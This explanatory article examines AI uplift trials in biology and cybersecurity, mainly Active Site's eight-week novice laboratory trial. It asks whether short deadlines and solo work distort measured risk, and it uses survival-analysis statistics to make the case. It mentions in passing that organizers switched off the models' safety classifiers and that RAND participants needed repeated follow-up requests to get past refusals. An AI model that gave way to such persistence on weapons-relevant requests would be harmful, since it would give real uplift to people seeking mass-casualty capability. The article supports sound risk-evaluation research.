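# Whether time limits and solo work in AI uplift trials understate what determined teams gain

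## What an uplift trial is and what its limits leave out

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task with an artificial intelligence (AI) model than without one. Researchers divide volunteers into two groups and give everyone the same task. One group gets a model, while the other has only ordinary tools, usually just the internet. The researchers then count how many people in each group succeed. Governments and AI companies run these trials mainly to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon that could cause mass casualties or break into computer systems. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

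Most published trials last hours, days or a few weeks, and in most, participants work alone. The adversaries that safety policies are meant to guard against could work for months in organized groups. A trial may therefore fail to measure much of the help AI would give them. It may also exaggerate that help, since the organizers usually supply things a real group would have to find for itself, such as a working laboratory.

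Researchers define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these trials, the research institute RAND has used it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has tied it to harm by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one. Most trials use something close to RAND's definition and measure how much better people perform with a model than with a specified set of other tools. Despite the name, a trial can also find that the model made no difference or made people perform worse.

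### The parts of a trial

In the summer of 2025 the research organization Active Site brought 153 novices, people with little or no training in the field, into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had two groups, or arms. The 77 people in one arm could use the internet and then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 76 in the control arm had only the internet, and firewalls blocked all known AI tools on their devices.

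What an uplift trial measures depends on what its control arm can use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial that used another AI model, Kimi K3, as the comparison. This design measures what a new model adds to the models people already have. Two models that both help a great deal would show no difference in such a trial, so that result would not mean that the new model adds nothing to a search engine.

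An uplift trial assigns participants to its arms at random. Otherwise, the people who choose to work with AI may differ from the rest in skill or motivation, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the model or the person made the difference. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest described in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, compared 120 teams using AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) with 958 human-only teams. That is far more than any trial has managed, but the teams were not assigned at random. In Active Site's trial, an independent statistician generated the random assignment, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. Small studies sometimes use each person as their own control. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026)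 had ten people without a science background alternate between tasks with models and tasks without them.

Participants also work alone largely because researchers need to keep the arms apart. If someone with a model gives a useful tip to a neighbour in the control arm, the neighbour's success shrinks the measured effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that participants who know each other or share a site may pass on information, and that members of a control arm can open a commercial chatbot after hours. Hong and colleagues, who wanted to imitate a novice with nobody to ask, blocked email and messaging apps, let participants read discussion forums but not post on them, and forbade homework. Researchers could instead assign whole teams to an arm so that tips within a team stay in the same arm, but 150 people in teams of three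 would yield 50 results instead of 150.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial substitutes a safer task. Active Site's participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Desk trials have people answer questions or write plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people write attack plans for fictional scenarios, which experts then graded. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A desk trial like this measures knowledge but misses tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up only through practice. Reflection lists laboratory skill, troubleshooting and access to materials among the other things its own desk trial left out. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real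 biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "real uplift" for a gain in what an unskilled person can do in a laboratory.

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory and used it to list what a stand-in task needs. Besides being safe and resembling the threat, the task should be hard enough that few or no people in the control arm finish it. If most of them finish, there is little room for the AI to improve the result. Such tasks are difficult to find, so they suggest making a suitable task harder, for instance by limiting supplies or time. Researchers may therefore set a deadline to widen the difference between the arms rather than to save money, and such a trial can show a gap that a few more weeks would have closed.

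The last part is a success criterion. Hong and colleagues set a measurable threshold for each task, with an easier milestone below it. Before the work began, they registered the completion of three core tasks as their main outcome. Participants could try as often as they liked within the eight weeks. Success in a trial always means success before it ends, so on that measure a participant who needed two more days counts the same as one who never started.

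Gupta and colleagues gave participants six hours and tried to allow for this limit in the grading. They reminded the technical graders that a real adversary might have weeks or months, and told them not to mark a plan down for being in bullet points if they felt fairly sure the participant could have filled in the detail. Plans that left out a crucial step still lost marks. This approach corrects for haste in the writing, but not for anything the participant would have learned with more time.

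### Risk ratio and absolute gain

Suppose that 5% of the control arm succeed, and 10% of the arm with AI. There are two common ways to compare these rates:

- The **risk ratio** is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it: 10% / 5% = 2.
- The **absolute gain** is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it: 10% − 5% = 5 percentage points.

Neither the risk ratio nor the absolute gain determines the other. A rise from 40% to 80% also has a risk ratio of 2, but the absolute gain is 40 points. A rise from 50% to 55% has the same 5-point gain as the original example, but a risk ratio of only 1.1. The control arm's success rate also limits how high the ratio can go. If 60% of people succeed without AI, the ratio can't exceed about 1.67, because the success rate with AI can't exceed 100%. This limit is why uplift trials need a hard task.

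When a task is so hard that few people succeed, however, the ratio depends on a handful of results. With 100 people in each arm, 5 successes without the model and 10 with it give a ratio of 2, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from about 0.7 to about 5.6. The model might therefore slightly hinder people or multiply their success rate by five. Difficult tasks and short deadlines tend to produce such low counts.

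### Why a model's own scores do not settle the matter

Researchers in biology and computer security run these trials because in both fields a lack of skill is a large part of what prevents people from causing the harm they intend, and a model might supply that skill. Romero-Severson and colleagues contrast biology with nuclear weapons, where governments can control the fissile material. Equipment for biological work is far easier to get, so the difficulty of the work is one of the main barriers. In computer security, the UK AI Security Institute commissioned a trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) explains that real cases of misuse had already appeared, but little was known about how the added risk is distributed among attackers below expert level.

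It would be much quicker to test the model alone with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score a model with no user involved. Luca Righetti of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, helped run the Active Site trial and has described why benchmarks stopped being enough. As long as models did worse than biologists on biology questions, companies could use the scores to help rule out a risk. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Companies could no longer use the scores that way, but a high score does not show that a novice could do the work with the model's help.

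One reason is that experts write the questions, using the right technical terms and stating the problem properly. A novice, as Hong and colleagues point out, may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong, and then has to carry out the advice by hand. The advice may also be worse than the scores suggest. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice in the transcripts of Active Site's participants.

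Benchmark scores can also understate what people can do with models. Most biology benchmarks take one answer to each question, whereas a person can spend hours working with several models, refining a plan and checking one model against another. Zhang and colleagues designed their trial around this possibility, but models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

In computer security, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents solved each challenge from RAND's trial in under an hour, whereas people with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones in eight hours. The agents ran on newer models and with much less human involvement, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of those two changes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposed framework for measuring harmful uplift, recommends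 that developers report separate scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. This would at least show how far the AI's results alone differ from those of a person using it.

### What the public trials allowed

The table gives the conditions of five public trials, with the year of publication.

| Trial | Year | Participants | Time allowed | Alone or in groups | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
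| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 2025 | 10 novices | About 3 days; two attempts | Alone, with expert help when stuck | Laboratory |
| Hong and colleagues | 2026 | 153 novices | 8 weeks (39 sessions of 4 hours) | Alone | Laboratory |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Scored individually | Desk |
| Gupta and colleagues | 2026 | 527 non-experts | 6 hours; one arm had 4 more to revise | Scored individually, with a facilitator on hand | Desk |
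| Aguirre and colleagues | 2026 | 157 people, from novices to technical users | 8 hours | Scored individually | Desk |

The longest of these consists of thirty-nine four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is only about four weeks of full-time work.

Few uplift trials study groups. Among earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 RAND trial that randomly assigned 15 "cells", groups playing attackers, to plan with or without a model. They list OpenAI's 2024 trial, which had 50 experts and 50 students, as a study of individuals.

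### Gains missed and obstacles removed

Trials may understate the danger because determined teams can work for longer and help each other. Righetti notes that many participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and that other people could take months to build tools that make it more useful. A trial that stops early misses both the later learning and the tools. If participants must also work alone, one who works out how to use the model can't show the others.

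But organizers also make the work easier. Active Site gave participants an equipped laboratory and materials, so they didn't have to acquire either. It also split the workflow into separate tasks, simplified some of them, and supplied models with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. At Los Alamos, an expert stepped in when people got stuck. Participants in RAND's trial still faced refusals, an obstacle that Active Site removed. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests.

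A single trial can be easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the conditions as deliberately very challenging for novices, who received no protocols and no training beyond laboratory safety and a short course in using AI. The ban on human help is especially hard to interpret. It held back both arms, but it may have held back the control arm more, because people without AI have more need of a knowledgeable friend. If so, working alone inflates the apparent advantage of AI while lowering what everyone achieves. Righetti thinks nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

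Part of the difficulty is that "understate" can refer to the risk ratio, to the absolute gain or to the final level that people with AI reach. Take the earlier example again, with 5% and 10% at the deadline, and suppose that the trial had gone on until 40% of the people with AI had succeeded. The final level is then four times what the trial reported, whatever happened in the control arm. The other two quantities depend on the control arm entirely:

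- If the control arm reached 20%, the risk ratio is still 2, and the absolute gain has grown from 5 points to 20.
- If it stayed at 5%, the ratio is 8 and the gain 35 points.
- If it nearly caught up, at 38%, the ratio has fallen to about 1.05 and the gain to 2 points. The short trial overstated both of these while it understated the final level.

Different people need different figures from this list. Someone preparing to defend against a group that already has AI needs the final level, regardless of where the ability came from. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the absolute gain, because multiplying it by the number of groups who try gives the expected number of additional successes. The risk ratio is easy to quote but hard to interpret without the starting probability, since doubling from one in a million and doubling from one in four both give a ratio of 2.

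## How a deadline changes the measured effect

The final level, the absolute gain and the risk ratio all depend on what participants would have done after the trial ended, which nobody observes. Medical researchers have the same problem when a cancer trial closes after five years and some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients lived at least that long. They handle this with survival analysis. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* notes that "survival" can mean the time before any event of interest, so the same methods can be applied to the time a novice takes to complete a laboratory task.

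### Censoring, success curves and hazard

A participant who has not succeeded after eight weeks might need one more week or might never succeed. Statisticians call this loss of information *censoring*. It also occurs when a person drops out or when something else makes further observation impossible (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003, *Survival Analysis Part I*). In each case, the recorded time is shorter than the true time to success.

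A Kaplan–Meier curve uses these incomplete records to show what share of people have succeeded by each point in the trial. It rises only when someone succeeds. (Medical papers often plot the share who have not yet had the event instead.) Suppose ten people start and two succeed in week 3, leaving 80% who have not succeeded. Two others drop out in week 4, which leaves six. One of those six succeeds in week 6, so the researcher multiplies 80% by 5/6 to get 67%, which puts the success curve at 33%. A simple count would give three out of ten, or 30%, because it treats both dropouts as failures.

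The 33% is right only if the dropouts would have done as well as the people who stayed. A deadline that falls on everyone at the same time doesn't bias this estimate. Dropping out might, because someone who leaves in frustration was probably doing worse than average, which would make the curve too high. If more people leave the control arm than the AI arm, the control arm's curve may be inflated more, making the AI look less useful than it is. Hong and colleagues counted dropouts as failures in the main analysis and censored them in the analysis of time to success.

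The success curve shows how many people have succeeded so far, while the hazard is the chance that someone who has not yet succeeded will do so in the next unit of time. Clark and colleagues show hazards that stay constant, rise, fall, or rise and then fall. For example, the hazard of death falls as patients recover from surgery. In an uplift trial, the hazard could rise as people learn from failed attempts, or fall once the most able have finished and most of those left will never manage the task.

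### A model that doubles the hazard

The constant hazard is the easiest to work with. If the hazard is *h* per week, the chance of success by week *T* is

P(success by *T*) = 1 − exp(−*hT*),

where exp(−*hT*) is the share of people who have still not succeeded. All the numbers in the examples that follow are illustrative, and none of them is fitted to a real task.

Suppose the weekly hazard is 0.01 without AI and 0.02 with it, so each week about 1% of the people still trying succeed without AI and about 2% succeed with it. After eight weeks with AI, *hT* is 0.16 and exp(−0.16) is 0.852, so 14.8% have succeeded. The table gives the results for three deadlines.

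| Deadline | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 7.7% | 14.8% | 1.92 | 7 points |
| 52 weeks | 40.5% | 64.7% | 1.59 | 24 points |
| 208 weeks | 87.5% | 98.4% | 1.12 | 11 points |

The eight-week trial overstates the ratio compared with a year-long trial, and it understates the absolute gain by a factor of more than three. The absolute gain peaks at 25 percentage points after about 69 weeks, when half of the control arm and three quarters of the AI arm have succeeded, and then shrinks as the control arm catches up.

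The risk ratio changes over time even though the model is exactly as helpful in week 200 as in week 1. While successes are rare, the success rate in each arm is roughly the hazard multiplied by the time. The time cancels out when one rate is divided by the other, so the risk ratio is close to the hazard ratio of 2. Later, the AI arm starts to run out of people who have yet to succeed, and the risk ratio drifts towards 1. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (2025) shows the same drift with a hypothetical cancer drug that halves the hazard in one group of patients. After five years the risk ratio is 0.53 instead of 0.5, and Dumas and Stensrud note that the gap would be larger with longer follow-up or more events.

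A longer trial also produces more successes, which makes its result more certain. With 75 people in each arm, the expected number of successes after eight weeks is about 6 without AI and 11 with it. After a year, it is about 30 without AI and 49 with it.

### Help that arrives late

In the first example, the model helps from the first day. Now suppose that people with AI spend the first four weeks learning to use it and make no progress on the task. After that, their weekly hazard is 0.02, as before, while the control arm's is 0.01 from the start.

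A trial that ended at six weeks would show that the AI did harm, with a success rate of 3.9% against 5.8% in the control arm. A trial that ended at eight weeks would show no difference, with both arms at 7.7%. At 52 weeks the success rate is 61.7% with AI and 40.5% without it. In this case the short trial understates the ratio of the success rates as well as the gain.

Four weeks is a long time to learn to use a chatbot, but it may not be long for a group that builds its own tools around a model. Medicine has similar cases, in which a treatment's effect changes direction over time. In *Restricted mean survival time*, Royston and Parmar (2013) give the examples of surgery that causes some early deaths but benefits the patients who survive it, and cancer trials in which the survival curves of the two arms crossed. They argue that no single ratio or difference can adequately describe such an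 effect.

Help can also come late because the task has several stages and the model is useful mainly in the last one. Suppose each arm has 100 people, the deadline stops all but 20 in each from reaching the last stage, and AI raises the chance of completing that stage from 10% to 30%. The expected number of successes would be 2 without AI and 6 with it, a difference too small to prove much. If everyone had had time to reach the last stage, the expected numbers would have been 10 and 30.

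### Floor and ceiling effects

A deadline can cause a floor effect, in which so few people succeed in either arm that the results can hardly differ, or a ceiling effect, in which nearly everyone succeeds. In the first example, a one-week trial with 75 people per arm would produce about one success in each on average. A four-year trial would approach the ceiling in both arms, and the 11-point gain would not show how much time the AI saved. Half of the people with AI succeed within 35 weeks, compared with 69 weeks in the control arm.

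A tight limit on time or supplies, which Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested to hold back the control arm, can also create a floor for the AI arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sensibly recommends checking for floor and ceiling effects in a pilot, but a pilot may not be enough. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran a pilot, and still found the work considerably harder for novices than expected. They suggest larger pilots or longer trials.

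### Measuring progress before the deadline

Researchers can learn more from a short trial by recording how far each participant got. In a hypothetical task with three stages that people must complete in order, suppose the weekly hazard of completing each stage is 0.05 without AI and 0.10 with it. After eight weeks, only 0.8% of the control arm and 4.7% of the AI arm have finished all three stages, or about one person against four with 75 people per arm. First-stage completion is much more informative, because 33% of the control arm and 55% of the AI arm have reached that point, or about 25 people against 41. After a year, 48% of the control arm and 89% of the AI arm have finished the whole task, so the first-stage difference at eight weeks was an early sign of a large effect that was barely visible in the number of finished tasks.

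Romero-Severson and colleagues argue for several well-defined measures of success at key points in a task, rather than a single pass or fail after a set time. Hong and colleagues tracked progress step by step and suggest that participants who get further may be more likely to finish eventually.

It is plausible that a lead in partial progress would turn into more successes with more time, but that depends on where people get stuck. A model might help novices choose an approach and order materials, then be useless for the step where most of them fail. The AI arm would then have a clear lead in partial progress but no extra successes, however long the trial lasted. Partial progress is therefore better evidence of eventual success when the AI arm is also ahead among participants who reached the hardest stage. Even that comparison can mislead, because the model may have helped weaker participants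 reach that stage, while only stronger ones reached it in the control arm.

Success rates measured at the deadline also leave out when each success occurred. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* gives the example of a hypothetical one-year study of six smokers and six non-smokers. One person in each group dies, so the risk ratio is 1, but the smoker dies after six months and the non-smoker after twelve. The death rates at the end of the year don't show this difference.

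A trial cannot calculate the average time to success if some participants have not succeeded when it ends. Royston and Parmar recommend the restricted mean survival time instead, which is the average time before the event, counted only up to a chosen horizon. In an uplift trial with an eight-week horizon, someone who succeeds in week 5 counts as five weeks, and someone who has not succeeded by the end counts as eight. This average equals the area under the curve showing the share of participants who have not yet succeeded, and the difference between the arms is the area between their curves. Unlike a single hazard ratio, this measure remains meaningful when the AI's effect changes over time.

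The average time saved still depends on the horizon, which Royston and Parmar say researchers must state. In the first example, people with AI save an average of two days over an eight-week horizon and about eight weeks over a 52-week one. The eight-week saving is small because most people in both arms have not succeeded by then, and each of them counts as taking eight weeks, however close they were to succeeding.

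The example with the four-week learning period shows why the whole curve matters too. Over eight weeks, the restricted mean makes the AI look slightly harmful because people with AI take about a day longer on average. The success rates at the deadline are equal. Only the curves show that the AI arm had no successes for four weeks and then gained them about twice as fast as the control arm. Anyone who saw this would want to extend the trial. With 75 people per arm, though, the steeper rise would consist of only about six successes in the AI arm against three in the control arm. Clark and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is often wide at the end of a curve. Hong and colleagues published such time curves for their laboratory trial.

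### Projecting past the deadline

The formula can project an eight-week result to a full year only by assuming that the hazard stays constant. Without an assumption about the hazard, the trial sets only a minimum for each arm's success rate at one year. If 14.8% of the AI arm and 7.7% of the control arm have succeeded by week 8, the rate at week 52 could be anywhere from 14.8% to 100% for the AI arm and from 7.7% to 100% for the control arm.

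*Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders*, a study of intensive-care patients with an irregular heartbeat, shows how wide such a range can be with real data. The researchers followed one group of patients for a median of only about five days and observed 10.2% of them die within a year. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of one-year mortality was 51.2%, but the data were consistent with anything from 10.2% to 94.4%. The hazard ratios relative to a reference group also changed over time, and were 3.5 to 4.9 times larger in the first 30 days than after the first year.

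The next table shows three situations that all produce the first example's result at eight weeks, 7.7% success without the AI and 14.8% with it. In the first, the hazards are constant and the AI doubles them. In the second, half the people in each arm can never succeed, and the other half have constant hazards that reproduce the eight-week figures. In the third, everyone has a weekly hazard of 0.02 once they have started, and the AI only saves them four weeks of preparation.

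| What lies behind the eight-week result | 52 weeks without AI | 52 weeks with AI | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazards, doubled by the AI | 40.5% | 64.7% | 24 points |
| Half of the people can never succeed | 33.1% | 44.9% | 12 points |
| The AI saves four weeks of preparation | 61.7% | 64.7% | 3 points |

A researcher with the full curves might recognize the third situation, because the control arm would have no successes in the first four weeks. No trial of realistic size could tell the first two apart, because their success rates at week 4 differ by less than half a percentage point, even though the gain after a year is twice as large in one as in the other.

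In both of the less favourable cases, assuming a constant hazard overstates what the AI adds in the long run. For a task with several stages, the same assumption understates it. Hardly anyone can finish such a task early on, so the hazard of finishing starts near zero and rises. In the three-stage example, a researcher who assumed a constant hazard based on the eight-week results would forecast one-year completion rates of 5% without AI and 27% with it. The true rates are 48% and 89%.

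Reporting the hazard ratio does not solve the problem, even though it stays at 2 throughout the first example. Dumas and Stensrud describe a hypothetical trial in which a drug halves the hazard for both healthier and sicker patients, yet the overall hazard ratio moves away from 0.5 over time. The sicker patients die sooner, and soonest in the untreated arm, so the survivors in the two arms stop being comparable. In an uplift trial, the most able participants would finish first, and faster with AI. The participants still working in the AI arm would then be weaker on average than those in the control arm, and the model would seem to become less useful even if it helped each person as much as before.

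Researchers can project with several different hazards, report the range of results, and say which hazards are likely given the task. For a long laboratory procedure, a hazard that rises at first is easier to defend than a constant one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter about the trial result itself. It asks researchers to state the study period in any claim, and it says that a well-run trial does not justify concluding that the effect will last beyond that period.

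## What novices did with eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site's trial ran longer than any earlier public trial of AI help in a laboratory, yet only nine of its 153 participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the nine had AI and five did not. Nine successes are too few to detect a small or moderate effect. Better evidence about the deadline comes from how far the other 144 participants got and what stopped them.

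### Results of the Active Site trial

The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone and could repeat a task as often as they liked. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end, so the AI arm did most of its work with older models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and virus production, for which Active Site chose a harmless virus. The other two tasks tested measurement skills. The table shows the share of each arm that succeeded.

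| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

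The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, which would mean no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear result. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would turn up by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, and a gap at least that large would turn up by chance only 2.5% of the time. This comparison is weaker than it looks because people who are doing badly may stop coming, so selecting by attendance can undo some of the balance that random assignment created.

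People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. This is the difference in restricted mean time over 53 days (33 days against 39), so it reflects both faster success and more people succeeding at all. Among participants who succeeded, those with AI needed a median of three attempts, compared with four in the control arm. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in speed on the other core tasks.

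Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, so that tasks with many successes could inform the estimates for tasks with few. The model estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval.) The model put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance. It is still the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests that AI probably helps modestly, could lower the success rate, and is very unlikely to triple it.

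### Statistical power

A trial's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per arm would have given the trial 90% power to detect that difference.

The control arm's actual completion rate of 6.6% greatly reduced the trial's statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Starting from 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means a rise to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed the effect of a model that nearly doubled the completion rate.

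By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 440 people per arm to have 90% power to detect that rise. If extra weeks had raised the control arm's success rate to the 18.8% that the planners assumed, about 190 per arm would have been enough to detect the same odds ratio. More time in the laboratory can therefore replace several hundred volunteers, as long as it produces more successes.

The result does rule out the large effect that many people expected. The confidence interval for the absolute gain on the core tasks runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) had predicted a gain of 15 points, from 12% to 27%. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting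 Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of respondents' forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably once they had seen the result and each other's forecasts. Respondents also predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These updates are all based on eight weeks of work by novices using mid-2025 models.

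### Two small trials with easier tasks

In 2024, Anthropic ran a trial in which eight people did fairly basic laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift and notes that everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Because of this ceiling effect, we can learn little about AI from the trial, but it does suggest that a lack of practical know-how holds novices back less than many had assumed, at least on simple work. Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger laboratory study, Active Site's trial, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that funded it together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio.

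At Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues set ten people a task lasting about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of AI about one time in four. On the first day, all five people with AI succeeded, as did four of the five without. The group without AI fell behind on the second day, when only one of its remaining four members succeeded.

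Participants then had a second attempt, with brief guidance from an expert if they were stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe one further success in each arm, which would make four with AI and two without, but they give the control arm's total as three. The second attempt therefore reduced the risk ratio from 3 to either 2 or about 1.3, depending on which total is right. Either way, the control arm gained proportionally more, as one would expect when a task is within most people's reach. The expert's guidance makes this hard to interpret, because it gave the control arm some of the help that the model was supposed to provide.

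The team's observations of how people worked may be more useful than the counts. In preliminary work, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. People found it distracting and went back to text, and the model often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model mostly avoided this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down, which matters in a trial lasting three days.

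### How participants used the models

Active Site's participants had much more time to learn what the models were good for. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and individual totals over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Forty per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image to the OpenAI or Google models, even though a photograph can be an easy way to show a model what has gone wrong. Uploads to Claude were not counted because its logs did not include them.

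Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because delicate work is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between the second week and the eighth, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it was helping. Frustration and effort stayed similar in the two arms, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI users' disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work.

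Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between how heavily participants used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to check. Heavier use went with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. Uploading more images made no visible difference either. With both arms combined, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had almost twice the odds of success.

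The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the opposite about usage. It describes internal studies in which novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no numbers for these studies, so readers can't tell how strong the relationship was or how people without AI fared. The two findings may not conflict, because an interval that reaches 2.73 is compatible with a sizeable benefit from heavier use.

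Neither finding shows what would happen if people used a model more, since nobody assigned participants to heavy or light use. Someone who gets further has more to ask about, which would make heavy use look helpful, but someone who is stuck may also ask more, which would hide a real benefit. Hong and colleagues think their participants may have lacked the skill to use the models well, and suggest more training in future trials. If they are right, a longer trial without such training might only give people more time to use the models poorly.

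### What the deadline explains

In its summary of the trial, Active Site lists the short timeframe, the difficulty of the tasks and the participants' inexperience among the likely reasons for the low success rates. Participants had much less than eight weeks for some tasks because Active Site released them one after another. The analysis of completion times therefore covers 53 days for cell culture, 44 for molecular cloning, 39 for virus production and 23 for RNA quantification. Participants could not start RNA quantification until session 23, which left them 17 sessions, or 68 hours.

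Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could start virus production. The median time to do so was 31 days with AI and 45 without, which left the median participant about 22 days for virus production with AI and about eight without. Some of the AI arm's lead on virus production (18.2% against 11.8%) may come from this head start rather than from help with the task itself. In a longer trial, slower members of the control arm would also have had time to attempt virus production, and the ratio between the arms might have shrunk.

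Judging by when participants succeeded, more weeks would probably have raised the completion rate for molecular cloning in both arms, and with it the number of people who completed the whole core sequence. The published averages imply that people who succeeded at cloning did so around day 30 of the available 44 in both arms, although this rough calculation ignores dropouts. If successes had come at a steady rate, the average would have been close to day 22. Part of the delay is the minimum time that the work takes, but the pattern also fits a chance of success that was still rising, among those who had not yet succeeded, when the trial closed. The same calculation for virus production gives an average near the middle of the period, with no sign of a late surge.

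The best reason to think the AI arm would have pulled ahead with more time is its lead in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed the step. (The figure in Active Site's summary is 16 of 17.) For each task, they also estimated the probability that having AI made a person more likely to reach a later step, and these estimates ranged from 81% to 96%.

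Winning 21 out of 22 comparisons is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparisons come from only four tasks and one set of participants, so they are not separate tests. The steps of a task build on each other, so an arm that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at every later step even if AI gives no further help.

The single exception is important because it was the final step of molecular cloning. The AI arm led at every earlier step of that task but finished with 12 successes to the control arm's 14, so extra weeks might not have turned its lead into completed tasks.

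Cloning also decided the trial's main outcome. Fourteen people with AI succeeded at virus production, and they must have succeeded at cell culture first, but only four completed the full core sequence because the other ten lacked cloning. In the control arm, nine people succeeded at virus production and four of them lacked only cloning. Without the cloning task, 18.2% of the AI arm and 11.8% of the control arm would have completed the sequence, instead of 5.2% and 6.6%. That gap in favour of AI could still easily be chance, given groups of 77 and 76.

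### Where the models gave wrong advice

Researchers at the nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why cloning went so badly. Participants first planned the task on a computer, where a language model should help most, and then worked by hand. In the original analysis, planning hardly seemed to be a problem. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. If all 56 had a sound plan, the obvious explanation for the 44 failures would be a lack of practical skill.

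Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. They therefore looked at what each person had actually used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time:

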